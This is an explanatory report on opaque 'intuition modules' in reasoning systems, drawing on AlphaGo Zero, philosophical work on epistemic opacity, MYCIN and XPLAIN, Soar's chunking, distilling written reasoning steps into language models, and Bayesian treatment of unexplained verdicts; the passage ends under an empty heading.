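# Opaque intuition modules in reasoning systems: how their verdicts can be justified, and what is lost when their knowledge cannot be inspected

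## What an intuition module is, and what it means for one to be opaque

An intuition module is a part of a reasoning system that answers a question without passing on the grounds for its answer. A physician's first impression of a patient comes from such a module, as does the score a Go program gives a board position. The rest of the system, called the reasoner, calls the module and uses its answer in further steps. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this arrangement, mostly under other names, because it is unclear how far anyone should rely on an answer without seeing the grounds for it.

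### A search and a network that scores positions

The arrangement is easy to see in programs that play Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones, because the two parts are separate pieces of software. In DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), the module is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings were learned from games the program played against itself. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, the network takes a position s, meaning the stones on the board and the recent history, and returns a pair (p, v). Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v is a single number that estimates how likely the player to move is to win. Earlier versions of the program used a separate network for each of these jobs (DeepMind, 2017).

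The module's verdict is the pair (p, v), where p is a proposal and v is a score. In general, a verdict can be a judgement, a score or a proposal, with or without a confidence attached. The output includes no reasons for either p or v. A human teacher who thinks White is ahead can point to a dead group of black stones in the corner, but the network returns only the score.

The reasoner in AlphaGo Zero is a tree search, a procedure that plays out possible continuations and keeps a record of them. For each move a in each position s, the record holds the prior probability P(s, a) that came from the network, a count N(s, a) of how often the search has tried the move, and an average value Q(s, a). One simulation runs as follows:

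1. From the current position, the search repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)). The term U is large for moves that have a high prior probability and few trials so far.
2. When it arrives at a position that is not yet in the record, it calls the network once and stores the new probabilities.
3. It adds one to N for every move on the path, and sets Q for each of them to the mean of all the network's values below that move.

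In training, the program ran 1,600 of these simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then favoured the moves with the highest counts.

The record of the search is explicit reasoning, meaning reasoning in recorded steps that someone can examine and challenge separately. Anyone who has the record can find out why the program passed over a tempting capture by following that line of play and seeing that the average fell after White's best reply. But this is an average of values of v, and the record contains no explanation of why v was low.

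Silver and colleagues also measured how strong the module is on its own. Playing without search and always choosing the move with the highest probability, the network reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. A gap of 200 points on this scale corresponds to a 75% chance of winning for the stronger player. With search and five seconds per move, the rating was 5,185. The explicit search steps add a great deal, but a large part of the program's knowledge of Go is in the network, in a form that the search does not access directly.

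### Opaque to whom?

Whether the network or the search is opaque depends on who is examining it and when. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who brought the term "epistemic opacity" into the debate about computer simulations, defined a process as opaque to an agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) takes these elements to be the steps of a justification and distinguishes two ways an agent can fail to know them. The agent may have no access to the steps, for instance because a machine generates and discards them too fast. Or the agent may have access but be unable to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. How much time is too much depends on the agent.

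Under this definition, the opacity of AlphaGo Zero's network differs for the search, the programmers, and an opponent. The search receives only p and v, so it has no access to anything inside the network. The programmers can print every number the network computes on its way from the board to v, but they cannot survey that printout as a justification. It would contain more multiplications than a person could check in a lifetime, and checking them would only confirm that the machine had multiplied correctly. The printout would also have no labels for features of the position, such as a dead group in the corner. An opponent sees only the move, without access to the network or the search.

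Explicit steps, too, can be inspected only by those who receive a record of them. *TsuGO* (2026), a benchmark that uses Go problems to study how language models search, uses two Go programs as reference points. KataGo, which combines a network with search as AlphaGo Zero does, reports statistics for the moves available in the starting position and the main lines of play, but not its complete tree. Smargo saves the whole tree it explored, so its nodes can be counted.

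A pocket calculator is an easier case. Durán and Formanek allow an agent's existing knowledge to shorten the survey: someone who understands a half-adder, the small circuit that adds two binary digits, may accept its output without tracing its workings each time. By that standard, a calculator is transparent to an engineer who knows its circuits and opaque to most people who use one in a shop. A shopper can still do the sum on paper, which fully justifies the answer even if the calculator reached it another way.

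When a person catches a ball, her brain does something that approximates Newtonian physics, but she has no access to that process. A physicist with a film of the throw could work out the landing point step by step. Those steps would justify holding her hand there, but they would not be the steps her brain took. Her brain's process is opaque to her, and probably also to any scientist who studies her today.

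Whether opacity can be removed depends on its source. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes three kinds by who knows, or could know, how a system reached its output. With "shallow" opacity, the people affected do not know, but the institution that runs the system could find out. A typical case is a bank customer whose card application is rejected. With "standard" opacity, the expert analysts do not know either. With "deep" opacity, they could not find out, whatever they tried. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, also note that a system can be opaque to only some users, and that opacity can result from secrecy as well as complexity. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that an offender will reoffend.

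Both accounts concern opacity to people, namely users, data subjects and experts. In a system that combines a module with a reasoner, the module can also be opaque to the rest of the system, even when people understand it. For example, a calculator that a language model calls as a tool is opaque to the model but clear to the engineer who built it.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how their network learns, so opacity cannot be merely a lack of access. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses Humphreys's later term "representational opacity" for the related situation in which nobody can tell how a network represents its subject. The Go printout is an example, because it includes every number but does not show which of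 them, if any, represent a dead group.

### Two barriers between module and reasoner

The word "module" comes with a history. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on specialised systems with nine typical features, among them speed, automatic operation and an innate course of development. Two of the nine concern the flow of information, and people often run them together. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes them as restrictions in opposite directions:

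- **Informational encapsulation** restricts what flows in. While it works on its input, the module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the system.
- **Limited central access** restricts what flows out. The rest of the system receives the module's output and none of the intermediate results.

Modules that outside knowledge cannot influence are often also modules whose workings cannot be inspected. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Knowing the measurement does not correct the visual system's estimate of length, and the viewer cannot observe the steps that produce that estimate. AlphaGo Zero's network has both properties. Suppose it gives a position a high score, but the search finds, many moves deep, that a group in that position will die. The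 network takes in only the stones and the history, so this finding cannot change the score. The search has to outweigh the mistaken score with others.

Yet each barrier can exist without the other. The pocket calculator is encapsulated but not opaque to an engineer who has its circuit diagram. It cannot use the shopper's knowledge that she typed a price with one zero too many, but the engineer can follow every carry from digit to digit. Something similar may be possible for much richer modules. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, propose to model the human capacity for reasoning about other people's beliefs and wishes as a small programming language, with built-in terms such as "knows" and "wants". The language contains only assumptions about minds, so facts about mazes or the rules of tic-tac-toe have to come from outside.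 Anyone can read its definitions, but it is a formal proposal and does not establish that brains store anything so legible.

Speech perception shows limited access alone. Experimenters removed one sound from a spoken sentence, and listeners heard it anyway. When the same gap came before "-eel", they heard "wheel" if the sentence later mentioned an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange. Listeners' knowledge of axles and oranges apparently reaches the system that identifies the sounds, yet they have no idea how that system selects a word. In simpler versions of the experiment, only one English word fits the gap, so a defender of Fodor can explain the effect by a dictionary inside the language system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this explanation is weaker here, because several words fit and the context determines which one listeners hear.

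Only the second barrier is essential to an intuition module. A module may take in everything the reasoner has on record and still return only a verdict. It also doesn't have to be innate or occupy a fixed place in the brain. This is closer to the looser usage that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity* reports as typical today, in which a module is any suitably distinct and specialised component.

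A module can be encapsulated in the short term and still change over a longer period. Adults in some non-Western societies are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which suggests that years of visual experience, at least in childhood, shape the visual system, even though argument cannot change what a person sees in the moment. Similarly, search results change the Go network during training but not during a game.

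### Is intuition a separate way of thinking?

In his post *Intuition*, Rafael Harth doubts that intuition is a distinct mode of thinking. It is usually defined as the ability to gain knowledge without conscious reasoning, which he argues covers far too much. He proposes using the word whenever we cannot explain a result afterward, regardless of how we reached it. On his view, there is only one mode of thinking, and most of its steps are always hidden.

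Harth supports the claim with three examples. The first is catching a ball, which involves no conscious reasoning. Hardly anyone calls it intuition, because it does not seem to need an explanation. In the second, somebody is asked for 5 × 8 and "forty" comes to mind. Nobody calls this intuition either, since anyone could back up the answer by adding eights. In the third, a mathematician feels at once that a conjecture is true and, when asked why, finds a short proof after two minutes' thought. Before finding the proof she might well have attributed her belief to intuition, but afterwards she will cite the proof. The origin of her belief did not change in those two minutes, so the word "intuition" cannot have referred to that origin.

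This is a persuasive account of how people use the word, and it is compatible with the concept of an intuition module, which is defined by what the module passes on at the time, regardless of what anyone can explain later. In all three examples an answer arrived without its grounds, so all three involve a module, including the two that nobody would call intuitive. Harth has a very similar concept, "cognitive primitives", which are "computations your brain can run without consulting you", and people differ in which ones they have. A computer scientist has one that returns 1,024 for 2<sup>10</sup>, while most people have to keep doubling from 2. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, famous for answers he could not account for, had primitives that did the work of a month or more.

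There is no sharp division between intuition and explicit reasoning. When someone reaches 1,024 by repeated doubling, each doubling is itself a verdict from a primitive, with its own hidden computation. Explicit reasoning also has hidden steps, but it records intermediate results that someone can check, and how finely it divides the steps is a matter of degree.

Harth also declines to claim that each primitive corresponds to a physical part of the brain. That caution is sensible, although there is evidence that some abilities have separate machinery. Brain damage can leave people unable to recognise faces even though their other faculties are normal. In AlphaGo Zero, the network is known to be a separate component, since the programmers can switch off the search and watch the network play.

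Two related definitions are stricter than this report needs. One account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) equates an intuition with a belief that a person forms without consciously inferring it from another belief. The entry objects that people can have an intuition they do not believe, as when a premise of a paradox still seems true after they have worked out that it is false. A module's verdict is likewise an input that the reasoner may reject. D'Alessandro and Stevens, writing about mathematics, define "mature intuition" as a capacity for fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference. This describes only good modules, but bad ones return verdicts in the same way, and the reasoner cannot tell from a verdict alone which kind produced it.

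### Justification and causal explanation

Harth's third example also shows that the question "why do you believe the conjecture?" has two correct answers. One is the proof, a justification that makes the belief reasonable for the mathematician and for anyone else who can follow it. The other is a causal explanation of how she came to believe the conjecture. That explanation cannot include the proof, because she believed the conjecture before the proof existed. Perhaps she believed it because it resembled theorems she had seen before, but she may never find out. If she said that the proof first convinced her, she would be wrong about how she came to believe the conjecture, even though the proof does justify her belief.

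A verdict can also be explained without being justified. Müller argues that when a bank's system rejects an application and the customer asks why, the customer wants a justification in terms of reasons, and a causal account alone is not enough. A complete trace of the computation might show that the customer's foreign nationality tipped the result, which would explain the rejection but also show that it was unjustified.

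This complicates the definition of opacity given above. Durán and Formanek treat a computational process as if it were an argument, so that surveying the process means surveying the justification. This works well for the calculator, because the steps in the circuit are also steps of the sum. It does not work for the conjecture, because the justification is written out but the process that produced the belief is still hidden. A conclusion that first came from an opaque module can therefore have a justification that anyone can check, and finding that justification does not make the module less opaque.

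Most verdicts are never proved, and many must be used before a proof could be found. This raises three questions for any system with an intuition module. What justifies relying on a verdict when nobody can inspect how the module reached it, and is it enough that the process is reliable, as Durán and Formanek hold for computer simulations? When should the reasoner stop relying on a stored or immediate answer and work out the justification again? What does the rest of the system lose when the module is opaque, even if its verdicts are right?

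## How explicit reasoning is turned into knowledge that cannot be read

Some of the knowledge in intuition modules began as explicit reasoning. A medical student reasons from the biology of an infection to the choice of a drug, and twenty years later knows which drug to give without reasoning through it. Computer scientists call the result compiled knowledge. It produces answers quickly but no longer contains the reasoning or evidence behind them. The term comes from programming, where a compiler translates a program that people can read into machine code that runs faster.

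### The rules of MYCIN

Compiled knowledge can take a form that anyone can read. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, stored its knowledge as if-then rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) includes one of them, rule 543, also called the "steroids rule". It applies when a patient receiving corticosteroids has bacterial meningitis and only circumstantial evidence is available. The rule then records evidence for three organisms, with certainty values of 0.4 for *E. coli*, 0.2 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and 0.1 for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

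MYCIN could answer questions about its own reasoning, up to a point. In one consultation it asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. Instead of answering, the user types WHY three times in a row:

1. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed. By rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
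2. That matters because, by rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.
3. Corticosteroids matter because of rule 543, which bears on the organisms that are causing the meningitis.

Each reply links the question to a further goal, but none explains why steroids should suggest *E. coli*. MYCIN answers WHY only by looking up which rule contains the current goal and what that rule concludes about. The rule base links steroids to *E. coli* but omits the reason, which is that steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

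This became a practical problem when William Clancey and his colleagues built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Clancey (1983) reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that GUIDON could not justify the rules to a student, because MYCIN did not represent how the concepts in a rule fit together. A student could also draw the wrong lesson from watching a consultation. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is just the order in which people entered them. A student who sees it consider alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543) might look for a medical reason for that order, but there is none.

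Another rule omits many steps, going directly from a white blood cell count below 2.5 to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. Clancey's expansion runs from the low count to leukopenia (a shortage of white cells), then to immunosuppression, a compromised host, infection by organisms already in the body, the group of bacteria called gram-negative rods, and finally the three species. MYCIN has no parameter for leukopenia. The certainty values are compressed too. For rules with a causal basis, they generally combine a judgement of how probable a diagnosis is with one of how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment, and a reader can't tell from 0.4 alone how much each contributed.

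Even if a rule gives good advice, a user who does not know its justification cannot tell when to break it. Clancey's best example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. A physician who knows it can weigh the cosmetic and social harm against the benefit of the drug, and may prescribe tetracycline anyway if the child has an infection that might be fatal. Somebody who has only the rule cannot distinguish this case from one in which the drug itself would kill the child.

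Knowing the mechanism also helps with cases that no rule covers. Meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* once appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally catch it. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. An expert who knows how the disease spreads can account for these cases, but a rule that requires travel to the valley would miss them.

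MYCIN's rules can be read, but their justifications are hidden from anyone who has only the rule base. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised the rules for a successor system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original rule authors to work out what the parts of each rule were for.

### Keeping the derivation: XPLAIN

One remedy is to store the reasons when people write the program, since they are still available then. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, did this for a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. Some patients are unusually sensitive to it, such as those with too much calcium or too little potassium in the blood. The original program multiplied the dose by 0.75 if calcium was high, but its code did not record the reason, which is that high calcium makes a dangerous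 heart rhythm more likely. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

His system, XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer to write new code rather than explaining the old code. The programmer worked from two stores of medical knowledge and recorded how it wrote the code. The *domain model* is a network of causes and effects. In it, high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity (the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker), which can lead to ventricular fibrillation. The *domain principles* are general methods. One of them is to reduce the dose if the patient has a finding that can cause a dangerous change that the drug can also cause.

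To write the code, XPLAIN matches the principle against the model. The pattern fits twice, once with high calcium and once with low potassium, so XPLAIN produces two specific checks from one general principle. It stores both under the goal they serve, "anticipate toxicity", which is itself under "administer digitalis". This tree of goals continues down to operations so basic that the system does not explain them.

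With this tree, XPLAIN can explain why the program asks for the calcium level. When the user types "why?", the reply names the causal route from calcium to fibrillation, adds that digitalis acts by the same route, and concludes that the dose should therefore be lower. The old program replied only that it was beginning therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking calcium. XPLAIN can also state the general principle without going through every check. Because the explanation and the code come from the same derivation, they cannot diverge, as code and separately written help text can.

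Writing the principle down also lets people ask whether a check belongs under it. The old program treated thyroid function and advanced age as sensitivities. Swartout left them out of the new version on the grounds that they mostly slow the excretion of the drug and do not make the heart more sensitive to it. The old code contained only a list of factors and multipliers, so it did not show this difference.

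XPLAIN still takes its causal links as given, so it can report that low potassium increases automaticity but not the evidence for this. Clancey notes that a causal explanation can always go a level deeper, and that explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to chemical bonding. A system that keeps its derivations can therefore keep them only down to some chosen level.

### Chunking in Soar

In MYCIN, people left out the reasoning. Soar, a general problem-solving program in development since the 1980s, leaves it out automatically, through a mechanism called chunking. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) gave an early detailed account of this mechanism. Like MYCIN, Soar has a long-term store of if-then rules. It also has a working memory, which holds the facts of the current situation.

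In this invented example, which follows the published procedure, a Soar program has to choose an antibiotic for a child. Its working memory contains four facts: the patient is under eight (A), tetracycline is a candidate (B), a weaker antibiotic is also a candidate (C), and the patient has a fever (D).

1. **Impasse.** No rule prefers one drug to the other, so the program cannot continue. Soar classes this as a tie. An impasse also occurs if the rules suggest no change at all, contradict one another, or reject every option.
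2. **Subgoal.** Soar sets up a temporary workspace, the substate, for resolving the tie. Four rules fire there. From A and B, one rule derives that the drug will settle in growing bone (E). From E, another derives that the permanent teeth will discolour (F). A third derives from D that the infection is still active (G). The last derives from F and C that the program should reject tetracycline (J).
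3. **Result.** J concerns the original choice, so it passes from the substate to the level above. Only one candidate is left and the tie is over.
4. **Tracing of dependencies.** Soar works backwards from J. The rule that produced J used F and C. C was there before the impasse, so it becomes a condition of the new rule. F came from E, and E came from A and B, which were also there before. The trace never reaches D or G, because J did not depend on them.
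5. **New rule.** Soar adds the rule A & B & C → J to its long-term store, with variables in place of this particular patient. The new rule is the chunk.

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes how Soar then deletes the substate. The facts about bones and teeth disappear with it. When the next young patient arrives, the chunk fires at once and no impasse occurs. The program has in effect produced its own tetracycline rule, which, like the one in MYCIN, leaves out the reason for the rule.

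The backward trace determines how widely the new rule will apply. In the 1985 version, Soar collected every earlier fact that any rule had matched during the subgoal. D would then have become a condition, and the chunk would have worked only for children with a fever. By 1990, the trace followed only the facts that had contributed to the result (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*). Later versions also analyse why each rule matched, not just which values it matched, according to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the chapter on chunking in the current Soar manual. As a result, an arithmetic program that learned 1,263 separate rules under version 9.4 learned only 8 rules, each more general, under version 9.6.

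A programmer can print a chunk like any other rule, but Soar itself cannot read it because, as Tambe and colleagues point out, its rules can fire but cannot examine the store of rules. To the reasoner, a chunk is a small intuition module, since it delivers only J. The current version of Soar does offer programmers something close to XPLAIN's record. If they request it in advance, a component called the explainer saves every rule firing behind a chunk, and they can browse the derivation afterwards. The explainer is for debugging, and the chunk works the same way without it.

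### Permanent chunks and temporary justifications

Soar can also run with learning switched off. When a substate then produces a result, Soar still traces the dependencies, but it builds a temporary rule called a "justification", a technical term with a narrower meaning than usual. This rule contains actual values instead of variables, so in the example it would be about this child and these two drugs. Soar removes the rule as soon as its conditions no longer hold.

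Suppose the pharmacy runs out of the weaker antibiotic, so C becomes false. The temporary justification disappears, and the rejection of tetracycline loses its support. If the program had learned a chunk instead, the chunk would not fire either, because C is one of its conditions. But it would stay in memory and fire again for the next patient whose case met all its conditions. A temporary justification works as a small dependency record, a stored list of the premises on which a conclusion rests. Truth-maintenance systems keep such records for all their conclusions.

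Either kind of rule can be wrong if its conditions omit a premise, which happens when the trace used for chunking doesn't capture everything the result depended on. Suppose the last rule in the example also required that the substate contain no note that the infection threatens the child's life. Soar has no general way to work out why a temporary note was absent, so by default it ignores this requirement when it builds the chunk. The chunk would then reject tetracycline even for a child whom only tetracycline could save. Such rules are called overgeneral because they apply in situations where the original reasoning would never have occurred. Programmers can stop Soar from learning in such cases, but in some programs this would prevent it from learning anything.

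The manual describes other ways for a premise to be left out of the trace. By default, chunking omits rules that only rank the options, on the assumption that they make a search faster without affecting whether its result is correct. That assumption fails if a program relies on the ranking to exclude wrong answers. Chunking can also miss a premise when the reasoning in the substate uses something from Soar's long-term memory for facts. Soar might retrieve a fact because it was the most active one at that moment, and chunking has no access to the reasons for the retrieval. Next time a different fact may be the most active, and the old chunk would then give an answer that the full reasoning would not. The chunk therefore inherits the uncertainty of an opaque component, and nothing in the rule indicates this.

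The manual also gives a test of a chunk's correctness. If the chunk were prevented from firing, Soar would have to reason through the problem again, and it should reach exactly the same result. Applying this test every time would repeat the reasoning that chunking is meant to avoid.

### The utility problem

Sometimes a rule saves no time, because the program must spend time comparing the rule's conditions with the facts in working memory before it can fire. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) write in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that the cumulative benefits of such knowledge "must outweigh the cumulative costs" of testing whether it applies. When the testing takes more time than the knowledge saves, researchers call this the utility problem.

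Tambe and colleagues counted how many actions Soar needed for each of eight tasks before and after chunking, and measured how long the matching took in total. A speed-up below 1 means Soar became slower.

| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Speed-up in total matching time |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.59 times | 10.27 |
| Water jug | 9.13 times | 5.22 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20 times | 5.16 |
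| Farmer | 11.09 times | 5.04 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.53 times | 0.99 |
| Grid | 13.54 times | 0.85 |
| 2-Queens | 5.21 times | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 6.59 times | 0.25 |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in all eight tasks, but four of them ran no faster or became slower. The magic square task took four times as long after Soar had learned only five chunks. Such cases were rare, as these were the only four among several dozen tasks in the project's history. But the problem was serious for a program that has to react in time, because nobody could guarantee that learning would not slow it down at a critical moment.

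In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom attribute the extra computation to information that is discarded during learning. In a simplified version of the grid task, the program must find out whether it can get from point A to point C. A ranking rule puts moves to the right first, so the program goes from A to B to C. The learned rule leaves out the ranking and only requires that some point be next to A and that C be next to that point. Depending on the order in which it tests these conditions, the matcher may now have to generate every two-step path from A (six in the example). With b neighbours per point and n steps, there can be up to b<sup>n</sup> paths. In that case the matcher does the search that the program had avoided by using the ranking, and the program's knowledge can no longer guide it.

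Tambe and colleagues proposed restricting the language in which people write the rules, to guarantee that no rule takes much computation to match. The same task can then require many more rules. Kim and Rosenbloom instead kept some of what learning had discarded: the ranking, the treatment of equivalent partial matches as one, and the structure of the original reasoning. They proved that a rule learned in this way never takes more computation to use than the problem solving it replaces, though some rules apply less widely.

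### Networks that learn the results of a search

A neural network avoids the matching problem because it performs roughly the same computation for every input, however much it has learned. It also has no separate rules to print. AlphaGo Zero is a clear example of a program that compiles its own explicit reasoning into a neural network. DeepMind reports that the network began with no knowledge of Go and that the program at first played randomly against itself.

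Training works as follows. In each position s of a game, the program runs its search, guided by the current network. The search yields an improved set of move probabilities π, in which a move a gets a higher probability π(a) the more often the search tried it. At the end of the game, the result z is recorded as +1 if the player to move in s won and −1 if that player lost. The programmers then adjust the network's settings θ so that its own outputs (p, v) for the same position come closer to these targets. Silver and colleagues do this by minimising

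L(θ) = (z − v)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the difference between the score v and the actual result of the game. The sum is smallest when p equals π, so minimising it moves the network's immediate proposal towards what the search found by looking ahead. The last term keeps the settings from growing too large. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.1, but the search spent 1,120 of its 1,600 simulations on it. If π is the share of simulations, the target for that move is 0.7. After enough training, the network gives the move a high probability before any search. The next search then starts from better proposals, looks further along the good lines and produces better targets for the next round.

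The target π contains none of the lines of play that led to it. The search may have rejected a capture because of White's reply six moves later, but the network learns only that the capture should have a low probability. The next search can rediscover the reply, but the network alone cannot produce it. Training also does not transfer everything that search contributes, since search still adds more than 2,000 Elo points to the final network's rating.

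*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other board games, again with search during play. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, tested how well a chess network could play without searching. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in ten million human games, which produced about 15 billion examples. A network with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move once and chooses the best. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess.

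Stockfish based each estimate on a line of play, but the network received only the estimates. Because the network also had to play well in positions outside its examples, it cannot simply have stored Stockfish's answers. It must have learned some general way of judging positions, but neither the examples nor its output shows what that is.

### From written steps to direct answers

Language models offer a closer parallel to the physician who once reasoned and now simply knows. Many of them solve problems better if they write out intermediate steps first. Developers can train a model to skip these steps. Let x be a question, r the written steps and y the answer. A teacher model T produces steps and then an answer, the developers delete the steps, and a student model with settings θ learns from the pairs (x, y) that remain by minimising

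L(θ) = −E[log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)],

where E is the average over the teacher's answers. The teacher and the student can be the same model before and after training. The best the student can do is to match the teacher's overall probability for each answer,

p<sub>T</sub>(y | x) = Σ<sub>r</sub> p<sub>T</sub>(r | x) p<sub>T</sub>(y | x, r).

This formula sums over all the chains of steps that might have led to y. If the teacher reaches the right answer by a sound argument half the time and by a lucky mistake the other half, the student's target is the same as if every argument had been sound.

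Yu, Xu, Weston and Kulikov tried a version of this in 2024, in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. System 2 and System 1 are psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, intuitive thinking. They retrained the model mainly on answers that its repeated attempts agreed on, because they had no correct answers to check against. On several tasks, the retrained model gave better direct answers than before, but the written steps for mathematical word problems could not be compressed in this way.

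Removing the steps gradually may work better than removing them all at once. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber first trained a small model to multiply with every intermediate step written out, then removed more of the steps at each stage of training. The final model multiplied two nine-digit numbers without writing any steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Training on questions and answers alone, without first learning the written steps, failed beyond four digits.

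Later work examined what replaces the written steps. In *CODI* (2025), Shen, Yan and colleagues trained one model to do the same task both with written steps and with a short series of internal vectors, and to reach a similar internal state just before the answer in both cases. On a set of school mathematics problems, a GPT-2-sized model, tiny by current standards, did about as well with the vectors as with the text. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues examined a model that had learned to multiply by the gradual method. They found that it still computes products of pairs of digits and stores them for later use, so some of the steps survived in a form that a user who sees only the answer cannot read.

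### Knowledge that never had a derivation

Not all of a module's knowledge comes from a lost argument that someone could in principle recover, though these cases may suggest otherwise. Clancey makes this point even about MYCIN, whose rules people often called compiled knowledge. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. He concludes that the rules were, for the most part, patterns that had evolved in practice because they worked for ordinary problems, and that their authors had not composed them from steps of reasoning.

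Some of the patterns, like the tetracycline rule, had a known mechanism, even if the physician who used them had never thought it through. Clancey's classification of causal rules also includes *empirical associations*, correlations whose underlying process nobody understands. The evidence for such a rule is the cases in which the two things occurred together. No chain of reasoning from one to the other has been left out, because nobody had one. XPLAIN could have recorded only that such a rule came from case data.

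A single network can contain both knowledge that was once reasoned out explicitly and knowledge that never was. In AlphaGo Zero, the move probabilities p are trained on π, which a search worked out in recorded steps. The score v is trained on z, the result of the game, which was never derived by reasoning from the features of the position. Since both outputs come from the same settings θ, even the programmers can't sort the settings into those that came from search and those that came from results. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating the moves of human experts. Those experts may have had excellent reasons for their moves, but the game records contain only the moves, so the network received data without any derivation.

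The difference matters when someone wants the grounds for a verdict. If the knowledge was once explicit, the procedure that produced it often still exists and can run again. A programmer can disable a chunk and let Soar reason through the impasse, run Stockfish on the position, or ask the teacher model for its steps. This yields a justification, but it may not be the original one, because a model that writes out its steps again may take a different route. An empirical association has no such procedure to repeat, but one can go back to the cases and count how often it held, or do new research into the mechanism, which may show that there is none.

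## How much evidence an unexplained verdict provides

Nurses in neonatal intensive care units can sometimes tell that an infant is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that when researchers asked the nurses how they made this judgement, they could not at first describe it. A physician who hears such an unexplained warning cannot examine the reasons for it, but she can still treat it as evidence by asking how often such warnings occur when there is an infection and how often when there is none.

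### From error rates to a probability

Suppose 20% of the slightly unwell infants on a ward are infected. This is the prior, the probability of infection before anyone consults the nurse. Suppose the nurse gives a warning for 90% of the infected infants (her hit rate) and 10% of the others (her false-alarm rate). These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure real ones. Among 100 infants, 20 are infected, and she gives a warning for 18 of them and for 8 of the 80 who are not infected. So 18 of her 26 warnings are correct, and the probability of infection after a warning is about 69%.

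With I for infection and W for a warning, this is Bayes' theorem:

P(I | W) = P(W | I) P(I) / [P(W | I) P(I) + P(W | ¬I) P(¬I)] = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The calculation is often easier with odds. The prior odds of infection are 20 to 80, or 1:4. A warning multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 90/10 = 9. The new odds are 9:4, which is again a probability of 69%. The calculation uses only the nurse's hit and false-alarm rates, so it can be done without knowing what she noticed. Whether good rates are enough to justify a belief is a separate question.

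A module's silence is also evidence, and the ratio does not measure it. A nurse who warned about only 45% of infected infants and 5% of the others would also have a ratio of 9, so her warnings would be as strong as the first nurse's as evidence of infection. But when she gave no warning, the probability of infection would fall only to about 13%, compared with about 3% when the first nurse gave none.

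The prior also matters. *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) works through a test for a disease that affects 1% of people. The test has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its ratio is 18, twice the nurse's. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 15% chance of having the disease, because healthy people so outnumber sick people that they produce most of the positive results.

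A module's hit rate and false-alarm rate also depend on where it is used. Kahneman and Klein mention that a few of the cues the neonatal nurses used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. If the nurse in the example moves to an adult ward, her hit rate might fall to 60% and her false-alarm rate rise to 40%. With the same prior of 20%, her warning would raise the probability of infection only to about 27%. She may feel just as sure as before, and a physician who relied on the old rates would estimate the probability at 69%.

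### When a second module agrees

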